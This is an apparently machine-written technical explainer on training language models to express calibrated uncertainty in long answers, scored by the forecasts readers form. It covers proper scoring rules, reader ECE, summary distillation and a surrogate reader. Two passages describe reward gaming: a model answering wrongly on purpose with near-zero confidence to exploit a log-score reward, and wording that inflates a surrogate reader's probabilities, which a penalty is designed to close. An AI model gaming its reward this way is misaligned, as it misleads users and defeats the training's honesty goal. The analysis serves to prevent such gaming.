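# Training language models to express uncertainty in long answers by scoring what readers come to believe

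## Confidence, calibration and the problem of long answers

A large language model writes text a fragment at a time, following patterns learned from an enormous body of text. When asked for a paragraph on a minor composer, it will usually supply a birthplace, a teacher, some works and a date of death. Some of these statements are based on plenty of training text and others on almost none, but the wording tends to convey the same confidence throughout. Researchers call the confident falsehoods hallucinations, and readers can't identify them from the wording alone.

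One remedy is to make models more accurate. Another is to train a model to match its wording to its accuracy, so that it states claims without hedging where it is nearly always right and uses "probably" or "about 60%" where it is right less often. In this report, the *writer* is the language model being trained, and the *reader* is the person or model that reads its text.

### Calibration and its usual measure

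A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the predicted outcomes occur. When a calibrated weather service announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. Likewise, 90% of the claims that a calibrated model makes with 90% confidence are correct. A single false claim made with 90% confidence does not show whether a model is calibrated, because calibration is a property of many forecasts.

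The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into groups ("bins") by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the forecasts. Suppose a model makes 100 claims at three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
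|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.00 |
| 30% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Zero would be perfect.

If a second model makes the same 100 claims, 60 of them correct, and attaches "60%" to every one, all its forecasts fall into one bin. Confidence equals accuracy in that bin, so the ECE is 0, but the confidence does not help separate correct claims from incorrect ones. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the same problem in weather forecasting. A forecast that always repeats the historical average is calibrated by construction but often lacks *sharpness*, meaning that it does not concentrate probability on particular outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery hold that a forecaster should make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

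A truthful forecaster can have a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than an untruthful one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a batch of events whose true probabilities are scattered between one third and two thirds. If a forecaster always answers 0.5, their ECE shrinks toward zero as the batch grows. If they report each true probability exactly, their ECE is at least one third. This is because every forecast is different, so each event gets its own bin, where accuracy can only be 0 or 1 and is therefore at least one third away from the forecast. Wider bins reduce this effect but don't remove it. Hartline, Hu and Wu propose a different measure, which splits the forecasts at a random threshold and squares the total error on each side, and they prove that its expected value is lowest for truthful forecasts.

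Most papers on language models still report ECE, so it should be paired with something else. One option is the reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would appear on this diagram as a single point. The other option is a score on which the constant forecaster cannot get the best result.

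### Scores that make honesty the best policy

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy first stated the general concept clearly in 1956.

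Two strictly proper rules matter most for language models. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that proved correct. It is never above zero, and higher is better. (Papers differ on the sign: some write both rules as penalties and others write both as rewards.)

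Take a yes/no question where the true chance of "yes" is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. The log score, with natural logarithms, ranks the two reports the same way:

| Reported chance of "yes" | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
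| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.765 |

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster always does best by reporting the true chance. If the true chance is *p* and the report is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. If a forecaster is instead rewarded in proportion to the probability placed on the right answer, and the true chance is 0.7, the best report is 1.

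The two rules differ at the extremes. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, while the log score falls to minus infinity when a forecaster gives the correct answer zero probability. In the table, the log score is also worse for the overconfident 0.9 than for the underconfident 0.5, while the Brier score is the same for both.

On the 100 claims described earlier, the model with three levels of confidence has an average Brier score of 0.198, and the one that always states 60% has 0.24. This reverses the ranking by ECE. A proper score rewards both calibration and informativeness, which makes it a better training target than ECE.

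### Training a model on a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training after a model's initial training on text into stages that use different methods. In *supervised finetuning*, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers by making them more probable. This works when someone can write down the desired answer, but that is awkward for expressions of doubt because the right amount depends on what the particular model gets wrong.

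*Reinforcement learning* needs only a way to grade answers. The model writes its own answers, a program or a second model gives each a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts far from its starting point, because a learned grader is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the reward and makes answers that score above the prediction more likely, while limiting the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the extra network and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers the model wrote for the same prompt.

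*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model without a separate grader. It uses pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show that this pursues the same goal as fitting a grader to the preferences and then running reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. For calibration training, PPO and GRPO can use a log score or a Brier score directly, whereas DPO needs the scores converted into pairs of preferred and rejected answers first.

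### One question, one answer

Research on calibrated wording began with chatbots that gave one answer at a time. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "linguistic calibration" for a match between the doubt a chatbot expresses and the likelihood that it is wrong. They asked trivia questions of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot for casual conversation, and had human raters judge whether each answer was correct and how confident it sounded. BlenderBot answered 4.8% of the questions correctly. About 29% of its answers sounded confident, but only about 14% of those were correct.

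To fix this, they trained a second network, the calibrator, to predict whether an answer was correct from the question, the answer and BlenderBot's internal activations. They also finetuned BlenderBot to restate an answer in a confident or doubtful tone on command, and used the calibrator's estimate to choose the tone. Confident answers were then correct 38.9% of the time, with overall accuracy practically unchanged. Most of that gain came from sounding confident much less often, on 72 of 3,793 questions instead of 1,062. The calibrator's ECE was very low, at 0.018, but answering "5%" to every question would score about as well because the chatbot is right only one time in twenty.

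Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained a model to state its own confidence without a second network to control the tone. They objected to the older practice of inferring confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its next fragments of text. Those probabilities apply to particular wordings, so a correct claim may have low probability in any one phrasing because there are many ways to phrase it. They instead finetuned GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a confidence such as "61%". The training target was GPT-3's actual success rate on that type of problem.

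GPT-3 learned to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, and this skill transferred unevenly to other kinds of problem. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below some number, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.341 for a fixed guess carried over from the training problems. On multiplication and division it did no better than the fixed guess (0.155 against 0.153). When five verbal levels replaced percentages, meaningless names for the levels worked slightly better than "lowest" or "highest", which suggests that GPT-3 was learning a code more than drawing on the words' ordinary meanings. Lin and colleagues used supervised finetuning because it was easy to run, and remarked that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled.

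The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knows. For single answers, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had the model also state its confidence and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence from the reward. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, ECE fell from 0.37 under the usual reward to 0.03, while accuracy changed little, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the average ECE was 0.21, half that of the usual method but still far from calibrated.

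The choice of scoring rule can determine whether a model gains by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer plus the log score of its confidence. If it tries to answer correctly and reports 30% confidence, it gets 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. If it gives a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero, it gets about 0. With the Brier score in place of the log score, the honest attempt averages 0.09 and the deliberate error still gets about 0, so the model does better by trying. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call the deliberate error confidence reward hacking. They worked out which rewards prevent it and showed that models do learn it on practical datasets when the reward permits.

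### Why a paragraph is harder

All these methods assume a single answer that is either right or wrong, and a single confidence to compare with that verdict. The assumption goes back to classifiers, programs that choose among fixed labels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that accurate modern classifiers were often badly calibrated, and that temperature scaling, which rescales all of a network's raw scores by one number, was usually enough to correct this. A paragraph has no fixed list of labels and no single score to rescale.

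A paragraph contains many claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a claim as a statement that makes one factual assertion, can be supported or contradicted by evidence, and makes sense outside its context. Our composer's biography might contain a dozen. If ten are true and two are false, neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes the paragraph. The share of true claims is a poor substitute because a writer could raise it by adding facts everybody knows, and because it ignores whether the writer flagged the two false claims as uncertain.

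The model's internal probabilities do not supply the calibrated confidence that the text lacks, either. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measured them in long answers made of items whose correctness was known in advance. The ECE of the raw probabilities rose from roughly 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. Recalibrating them in bins substantially reduced the error but did not change the text. Another approach is to generate many answers and count how often each claim recurs. *DECK* (2026) lists as unsolved how to match claims across answers that paraphrase or reorder them, and which words a claim's confidence should come from when its phrasing varies.

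Writers can also express doubt in different ways, such as giving a percentage, saying "I believe", naming two possible birthplaces, or giving a decade instead of a year. Some of these apply to a single claim and some to a whole passage. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) splits the text into claims and gives each a number, which makes scoring possible again but doesn't show how someone reading ordinary prose would interpret "fairly sure".

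Band and colleagues proposed grading a text by how well a reader can forecast from it. In their example, a doctor reads a clinical note written by a model and then estimates how likely it is that the patient has each of several conditions. Unlike the note, this forecast concerns a single question with a single right answer, so a proper scoring rule applies to it directly. A note that gives the most likely condition about 60% and names the alternatives leads to a better forecast than one that flatly asserts the wrong diagnosis, even if the model could not have identified the condition for certain. Phrases such as "fairly sure" need no agreed definition, because they are scored by the probability the reader takes from them. A writer is therefore calibrated only with respect to a particular reader.

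## Defining calibration by what a reader comes to believe

Band and colleagues define calibration for long text through a sequence of events. A user sends the writer, a language model π, a query *q*, such as a request for a clinical note about a patient. The writer samples a text *z* from a distribution π(*z* | *q*) over possible texts. Later the user faces a related question *x*, such as "What condition does the patient have?" The user doesn't know the correct answer *y*, and forms a forecast by applying a reader function *f* to the question and the text.

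The forecast *f*(*x*, *z*) is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, that add up to 1. Let *f*(*y*) be the forecast probability of answer *y*. A doctor who reads a hedged note might give 60% to condition A, 30% to B and 10% to C, so *f*(A) = 0.6.

The writer is linguistically calibrated for a reader if and only if that reader's forecasts are calibrated over the questions, answers and texts that occur. When the text is a single answer with a confidence phrase and the later question is the query itself, the definition reduces to the notion Mielke and colleagues introduced for chatbots.

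### Three strengths of calibration

A forecast over several answers can match reality more or less closely. Band and colleagues take over three standard conditions from research on classifiers and apply them to the reader:

| Strength | Condition |
|---|---|
| Distribution calibration | P(*Y* = *y*, given that the whole forecast is *p*) = *p*(*y*), for every answer *y* and every forecast *p* |
| Classwise calibration | P(*Y* = *y*, given that *f*(*y*) = β) = β, for every answer *y* and every β from 0 to 1 |
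| Confidence calibration | P(the top answer is correct, given that its probability is β) = β, for every β from 0 to 1 |

Distribution calibration is the most demanding form. Among all patients whose notes lead the doctor to forecast 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, 60% must have A, 30% B and 10% C. The same must hold for every other forecast the doctor makes.

Classwise calibration is defined for one condition at a time. Of all the patients to whom the doctor gives a 60% chance of A, 60% must have A, however the doctor divides the remaining 40% among the other conditions. This can hold even if A is present in 70% of the patients for whom the doctor ranks B second and 50% of those for whom the doctor ranks C second, provided the two groups are the same size.

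Confidence calibration considers only the condition the doctor thinks most likely in each case, and pools the results across conditions. When the doctor gives that top condition a probability of 60%, it must be correct 60% of the time. Errors on different conditions can therefore cancel out. Suppose half of the notes lead to a forecast of 60% for A and 40% for B, and A is present in 80% of those patients. The other half lead to a forecast of 60% for B and 40% for A, but B is present in only 40% of those patients. Across all the notes, the top condition is correct 60% of the time, so the doctor is confidence calibrated, although neither forecast is accurate.

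The strongest condition is rarely practical to check. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that the number of distinct forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers, and each distinct forecast needs its own sample of outcomes. In free-text question answering, almost any phrase could be an answer. Band and colleagues therefore measure the weakest form with *reader ECE*, the expected calibration error of the probability that the reader gives to the top answer.

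### What calibrated forecasts are worth to a decision-maker

The doctor wants a forecast in order to choose a treatment. In decision theory, a loss function *L*(*a*, *y*) measures how bad action *a* is when the answer turns out to be *y*. A person who trusts the forecast uses its probabilities to calculate the expected loss of each action, then takes the action with the lowest.

Zhao and colleagues ask when such trust is safe. They call a forecaster *decision calibrated* for a family of loss functions if people can use its forecasts to predict their average losses correctly. This must hold for every loss function in the family and for every decision rule that would be best under at least one of them.

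This gives decision-makers two guarantees. The first is accurate loss estimation, which means they know their average loss in advance. This is useful when outcomes arrive late or never. The second is no regret, which means no other rule in the set would have had a lower loss. The trusting rule has the lowest predicted loss by construction, and predicted and actual losses agree for every rule in the set, so it also has the lowest actual loss.

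Each strength of calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for a particular family of loss functions. For confidence calibration, the family describes a person who can either give an answer or say "I don't know". The loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and a fixed β between 0 and 1 for "I don't know". The best rule is to answer only if the top probability is above 1 − β.

Let β be 0.3, so that the person answers when the top probability is above 70%. Suppose half of the forecasts have a top probability of 90% and half have 60%. The table compares the loss the person expects with the actual loss, first if the forecasts are calibrated and then if the "90%" answers are right only 60% of the time:

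| Rule | Expected loss | Actual loss, calibrated | Actual loss, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer above 70% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Always answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Never answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When forecasts are calibrated, the person's loss is what they expected, and no other threshold would have reduced it. The loss is 0.35 instead of 0.20 when forecasts are overconfident, and the person would have done better by never answering.

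Classwise calibration covers decisions about one answer, where the person accepts it, rejects it or says "I don't know", and false alarms may be more or less harmful than misses. Distribution calibration covers every loss function. Zhao and colleagues describe answer-or-abstain decisions as a tiny part of the tasks that people care about, and the example of the doctor choosing between two conditions shows what can go wrong in other tasks. Always treating the condition that the forecast favours is right for 60% of patients, while treating everybody for A would be right for 70%. The doctor is confidence calibrated but would do better by ignoring the notes, because the guarantee covers only comparisons with other thresholds for answering. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) also criticises confidence and classwise calibration for not ensuring good results when people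 use the forecasts for further tasks.

Forecasts in practice are only roughly calibrated. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) prove a bound on the average loss from trusting miscalibrated forecasts. For yes/no outcomes and payoffs between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss over all decisions is between ECE² and 2 × ECE, so an ECE of 0.1 means a worst-case loss between 0.01 and 0.2. Many people lose less than the worst case. In one of the paper's examples, it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change their decisions. For reader ECE, a bound of this kind can cover only decisions that depend on whether the reader's top answer is right.

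The no-regret guarantee is hard to check on data. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can appear to cause substantial regret in a sample of any size. When forecasts never repeat, each has a single outcome, so in hindsight one could replace every action with the ideal one. The same lack of repetition inflates ECE. The researchers propose that decision-makers round the forecasts before acting on them. Texts that state confidence in round figures, such as 50% or 75%, already do much of this rounding.

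The guarantees also hold only on average over many decisions, so a hospital could rely on them for its patients as a group but could not promise any one patient a low expected loss. And they are of little use for judging how good the decisions are, because a forecaster who always repeats the long-run frequencies meets all three conditions.

### The reward and its optimum

Real decisions would be hard to use for training, because developers would have to trace what users learned from a text through to the outcomes of their choices. Band and colleagues instead reward the writer with the log score of the reader's forecast, log *f*(*y*), averaged over queries, texts and questions. (In training, a small surrogate reader makes the forecasts, and a penalty keeps its probabilities adding up to 1.)

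One of Band and colleagues' sample texts is about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns. The correct answer is the silencer. The trained writer gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. A reader who takes these figures at face value gives the correct answer 25%, so the log score is log 0.25 = −1.39. A comparison model, trained only to be correct, stated without hedging that Maxim invented the machine gun. A reader who fully believed it would give the silencer no chance, and the log score would be minus infinity.

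Because the log score is strictly proper, the average reward is highest if and only if the forecast equals *p*(*y* | *x*), the true distribution of answers to the question. Band and colleagues conclude that a writer that maximizes the reward is distribution calibrated, assuming both writer and reader are "sufficiently flexible".

For trivia, this optimum has little to do with uncertainty. The answer to the question about Maxim is the silencer, so *p*(*y* | *x*) gives it 100%, and the best possible text makes the reader certain of it. A writer that did this for every question would be calibrated without hedging, because it knew everything. But even a perfectly flexible writer can't state facts it has never learned, so the optimum doesn't explain why a writer with gaps in its knowledge should become calibrated.

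Getting closer to the optimal score does not guarantee calibration in general. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can have the best proper score available to it and still be miscalibrated. In its example, the true probability rises in steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1, but the model is a logistic regression and can only fit a smooth curve. The best-scoring curve is miscalibrated, even though the model could have predicted 0.5 everywhere and been perfectly calibrated. Band and colleagues acknowledge that proper scores do not guarantee the weaker forms of calibration near the optimum. They rely on experience with classifiers, where optimizing such scores has usually worked.

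### Why a writer with gaps still gains from candour

A standard result about proper scores provides an explanation that Band and colleagues do not give. Let *S* be what the writer can tell about a question, namely which answers its training suggests and how strongly. Many questions look alike to the writer. For instance, across all the obscure composers for whom the writer has one weakly supported birthplace, that birthplace might be right 60% of the time. Each composer was born in only one place, but the writer cannot tell for which composers its answer is right. P(*Y* | *S*) is the distribution of correct answers across questions that look alike to the writer.

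The expected reward then splits into two parts:

E[log *f*(*Y*)] = −H(*Y* | *S*) − E[D(P(*Y* | *S*) ‖ *f*)]

H(*Y* | *S*), the entropy of the answer given *S*, measures how uncertain the answer remains after accounting for everything the writer can tell. It is zero if *S* determines the answer. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the reader's forecast is from P(*Y* | *S*). It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

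The derivation starts with a fixed *S*, for which the expected reward is the sum over answers of P(*y* | *S*) log *f*(*y*). Since log *f*(*y*) equals log P(*y* | *S*) minus log(P(*y* | *S*)/*f*(*y*)), the sum equals minus the entropy minus the divergence. Averaging over *S* gives the formula. The forecast must contain no information about the answer beyond *S*, which holds if the reader relies only on the text. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove the identity for proper scores in general.

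The entropy depends on what the writer knows, so wording can change only the divergence, which is zero when the text brings the reader's belief to P(*Y* | *S*). If the best candidate is right 60% of the time, the best text leaves the reader 60% sure of it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that forecasts equal to a conditional probability of this kind are always calibrated. So even a writer that knows very little gets its highest reward by making the reader calibrated.

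As an example, suppose every question has two candidate answers and the writer can tell apart two equally common kinds of question. On familiar questions its leading candidate is right 90% of the time, and on unfamiliar ones 60%. The table compares what it earns from different ways of writing, and then what a better-informed writer would earn, whose leading candidate is right 90% of the time on every question:

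| Writer | Confidence the reader takes from the text | Cost of ignorance (entropy) | Cost of wording (divergence) | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, candid | 90% or 60%, as appropriate | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Original, uniform | 75% every time | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.56 |
| Original, overconfident | 99% every time | 0.50 | 0.66 | −1.16 |
| Better informed, overconfident | 99% every time | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.47 |
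| Better informed, candid | 90% every time | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The uniform writer is right 75% of the time and conveys 75% confidence, so its reader is perfectly calibrated. The writer still loses 0.06 because the reader can't tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate this loss from miscalibration by splitting the divergence into the gap between the forecast and how often it comes true, and the available information that the forecast leaves out. For the overconfident writer in the third row, the two parts are 0.60 and 0.06.

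The fourth row scores slightly better than the first, even though its writer is overconfident and the first row's is candid, because the fourth writer's extra knowledge makes up for the poor wording. Bröcker makes the general point that we cannot tell from a score alone how two uncalibrated forecasters will rank, since one's advantage in information may outweigh the other's in calibration. A rising reward during training therefore doesn't prove that calibration is improving, so we have to measure calibration separately.

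This shows which behaviour earns the highest reward, but not that training will produce it. Błasiok and colleagues give a condition that is easier to meet than optimality. For yes/no outcomes, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its forecasts would improve a strictly proper score. Relabelling means replacing every forecast of one value with another value, such as every 90% with 60%. If claims that the writer marks as 90% likely are right only 60% of the time, writing "60%" instead would increase the reward without any new knowledge. A language model can easily make that change, so it should be close to calibrated once training has made all such simple improvements. This argument is heuristic, because training may stop too early and the penalty for drifting from the starting model may limit these changes.

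The argument also assumes that the model has some internal signal of which answers are likely to be right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives evidence for this. It applies the theory of Błasiok and colleagues to language models that have had only their initial training on text, and finds that they are well calibrated over the meanings of the answers they sample. When 60% of such a model's answers to a question have the same meaning, that answer tends to be right about 60% of the time.

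### What the definition depends on

If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 80%, the same text can be calibrated for at most one of them. A reader can also make any writer count as calibrated. Suppose half of a set of yes/no questions have the answer "yes", and a reader ignores the text and forecasts 50% every time. These forecasts are calibrated, so every writer, including one that produces gibberish, is linguistically calibrated for that reader. The same is true for a reader who already knows all the answers. Band and colleagues deal with prior knowledge by telling their readers, both people and models, to ignore what they know about the correct answer and rely on the text.

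Another difficulty is that experienced readers adjust for a source's habits. Hu and Wu describe how someone who has seen enough of a source's forecasts and their outcomes will learn that its "40%" really means 20%. A writer that consistently exaggerates could therefore be calibrated for its regular readers but mislead everyone else.

Calibration is an average over questions, so the definition also depends on which questions people ask. Suppose the claims a reader takes to be 90% likely are right 80% of the time in chemistry and 100% of the time in geography. With equal numbers of questions from each subject, the reader is calibrated at that level of confidence, but a chemistry student who uses the same writer gets overconfident answers. The reward also depends on the questions, and doesn't directly train the writer to be careful about claims that no question covers. Band and colleagues used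 existing quiz questions rather than the questions users really face, and suggest that future work collect a more representative set.

Finally, Band and colleagues assume that once we know the question *x*, the query *q* and the text *z* give no further information about the answer *y*. This holds automatically for trivia, since the question determines the answer. The text helps the reader only because the reader doesn't know the answer. In the clinical example, the assumption holds if *x* identifies the patient and includes all the medical details in the query. It fails if *x* is only "What condition does the patient have?" and the symptoms appear only in the query, because the query then adds information about the answer. Even if the assumption fails, the decision guarantees still hold with *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), since the proof uses the assumption only to replace that expression with the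 simpler *p*(*y* | *x*).

A text that changes the outcome is a more serious problem. If a doctor reads in a note that a patient will probably deteriorate, and therefore starts a treatment that prevents it, a forecast that was accurate when the doctor read it turns out wrong.

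## Training the writer: summaries, a surrogate reader and reinforcement learning

Band and colleagues tried the idea on Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. They first trained it to write paragraphs with expressions of confidence by having it imitate summaries of its own sampled answers. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust that confidence, basing the reward on an artificial reader's forecasts.

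Both stages need requests for a paragraph, each paired with a question that has a known answer. Band and colleagues made these pairs from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions. A commercial language model turned each question into a request, such as "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is." The writer gets only the request. The reader then gets the paragraph and the original question, and makes a forecast that the researchers can score against the quiz answer ("bird"). They divided the questions among the steps of training:

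| Step | Questions |
|---|---|
| Finetuning on summaries | 10,000 |
| Training the surrogate reader | 20,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40,000 |
| Shortlisting saved versions of the writer | 1,000 |
| Choosing the final version | 1,000 |

A further 1,000 questions supplied examples for prompts.

### Learning to hedge from eight attempts

Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more common only if the model already produces it sometimes. A model that never hedges would never be rewarded for hedging, so Band and colleagues first taught Llama 2 to hedge.

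For each of the 10,000 requests, Llama 2 wrote eight paragraphs. Its prompt contained eight example answers, which GPT-4 had written and the researchers had checked against Wikipedia. Claude 2, a commercial model from Anthropic, then condensed the eight paragraphs into one and expressed confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs name *Treasure Island* as the book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel, the summary should give that claim a probability of about 75%. Some summaries use percentages and others use phrases such as "I am fairly sure". Finally, the researchers finetuned the original Llama 2 on the pairs of requests and summaries. This step, called *summary distillation*, trains the model to write such a summary in one attempt, without first writing eight paragraphs or using a second model.

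Later evidence indicates that models need this kind of help. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked 16 language models to describe all the answers they considered possible, and compared each description with 50 answers sampled from the same model. Descriptions written in one pass were not consistently better than giving the model's single most likely answer. When the model first sampled 10 or 20 answers and then summarized them, the descriptions improved for nearly every model. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help, and it led one large model to write a hedged description for 36% of questions even though the sampled answers agreed. Kirchhof and colleagues tested prompting, not finetuning, so their results support the sampling step but don't show how well a model can learn to do without it.

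### How good a confidence is a frequency?

Eight samples give a coarse estimate. If a model would make a certain claim in 60% of its paragraphs, the share in a sample of eight is typically off by about 17 percentage points. Finetuning on thousands of summaries can average out much of this noise, but not a systematic error, such as a false claim that the model repeats in all eight paragraphs.

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, correct for such errors before finetuning. They sample 100 answers to each question and use held-out questions to measure how often answers that recur at a given rate are right. If answers that recur 90% of the time are right only 70% of the time, they become training examples for 70% confidence. On a multiple-choice exam, one finetuned model was right 76.6% of the time when it expressed its highest confidence, compared with 60.1% overall.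 Band and colleagues skip this correction and rely on reinforcement learning instead.

Frequencies can also be too extreme to teach a model intermediate levels of confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. For 84.6% of the questions, either all ten answers were correct or none were. After finetuning on these success rates, the model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it said 5%, and 77.1% of the time when it said 95%. It had learned to separate likely from unlikely answers, but it was badly underconfident at 5% and badly overconfident at 95%.

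An earlier, less successful version of Cacioli's experiment kept only the questions for which the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly every training example expressed high confidence. The finetuned model then gave near-maximum confidence to 98.4% of its answers. The summaries in Band and colleagues' method avoid this problem because they keep the model's wrong claims and their frequencies.

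*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a reasoning model's internal activations instead of frequencies. It trains a small classifier to estimate from these activations whether the model's answer is correct, calibrates that estimate, and finetunes the model to state it. This avoids the need to sample many answers, but it gives one confidence per answer and does not deal with paragraphs that make many claims.

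### A reader cheap enough for training

The second stage needs a reader to make a forecast from every paragraph the writer produces. Reinforcement learning ran for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, or about 770,000 paragraphs. Paying people to read them all was not feasible, and using a commercial language model would have been slow and expensive. Band and colleagues therefore used Claude as the *simulated reader* on a smaller set of paragraphs and trained a *surrogate reader* to imitate it.

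The obvious design would be a network that takes a question and a paragraph and outputs a probability for every possible answer. Such a network needs a fixed list of answers. That works for a classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, but the answer to a quiz question can be any name, date or phrase that a person could write down. Band and colleagues split the forecast into two tasks, each with its own model:

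- *ExtractAnswers* takes the question and the paragraph and lists every answer that the paragraph offers, such as "Sushi; Sashimi; Nigiri". It is a finetuned version of RedPajama 3B, an open model with three billion parameters.
- *ForecastProbs* takes the question, the paragraph and one candidate answer, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It has seven billion parameters and starts from the writer as it stood after summary distillation.

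ExtractAnswers is smaller than ForecastProbs only because all the models used in reinforcement learning had to fit in the memory of eight GPUs. The surrogate's forecast assigns each listed answer the probability from ForecastProbs and all other answers zero.

To create training data, the writer produced a paragraph for each of the 20,000 questions, and Claude listed the possible answers and gave each a probability. ExtractAnswers learned to reproduce the lists and ForecastProbs the probabilities, including the probability of the correct answer when the paragraph did not mention it. The reward depends on the correct answer's probability, so the surrogate has to detect when a paragraph gives that answer no support. The training loss for ForecastProbs is a proper score, so it is lowest when ForecastProbs outputs exactly the probability that Claude gave.

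Band and colleagues argue that a small model can do this because reading is "not a fundamentally hard task". A reader that only has to find "25%" next to "silencer" needs no knowledge of firearms. The argument is most convincing for paragraphs that use percentages. When a paragraph uses phrases like "I am fairly confident", ForecastProbs also has to turn them into numbers, and it can only learn Claude's interpretation of them.

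### Making the probabilities add up

Because ForecastProbs considers one answer at a time, nothing forces its outputs for a paragraph to add up to 1. This would leave a loophole in the reward. The log score looks only at the probability of the correct answer, so any wording that led the surrogate to raise all its probabilities together would increase the reward without giving the reader any information. Band and colleagues close the loophole with a penalty:

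reward = log *f*(*y*) − λ |1 − Σ*f*| + *C*

Here *f*(*y*) is the surrogate's probability for the correct answer, Σ*f* is the sum of its probabilities over all answers, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *C* is a constant.

Suppose some turn of phrase multiplies every probability by 1.5, so that they add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Whichever answer is correct, the log score rises by log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The penalty is 0.5λ, and its size decides whether the phrase pays:

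| λ | Gain in log score | Penalty | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | +0.16 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.50 | −0.09 |
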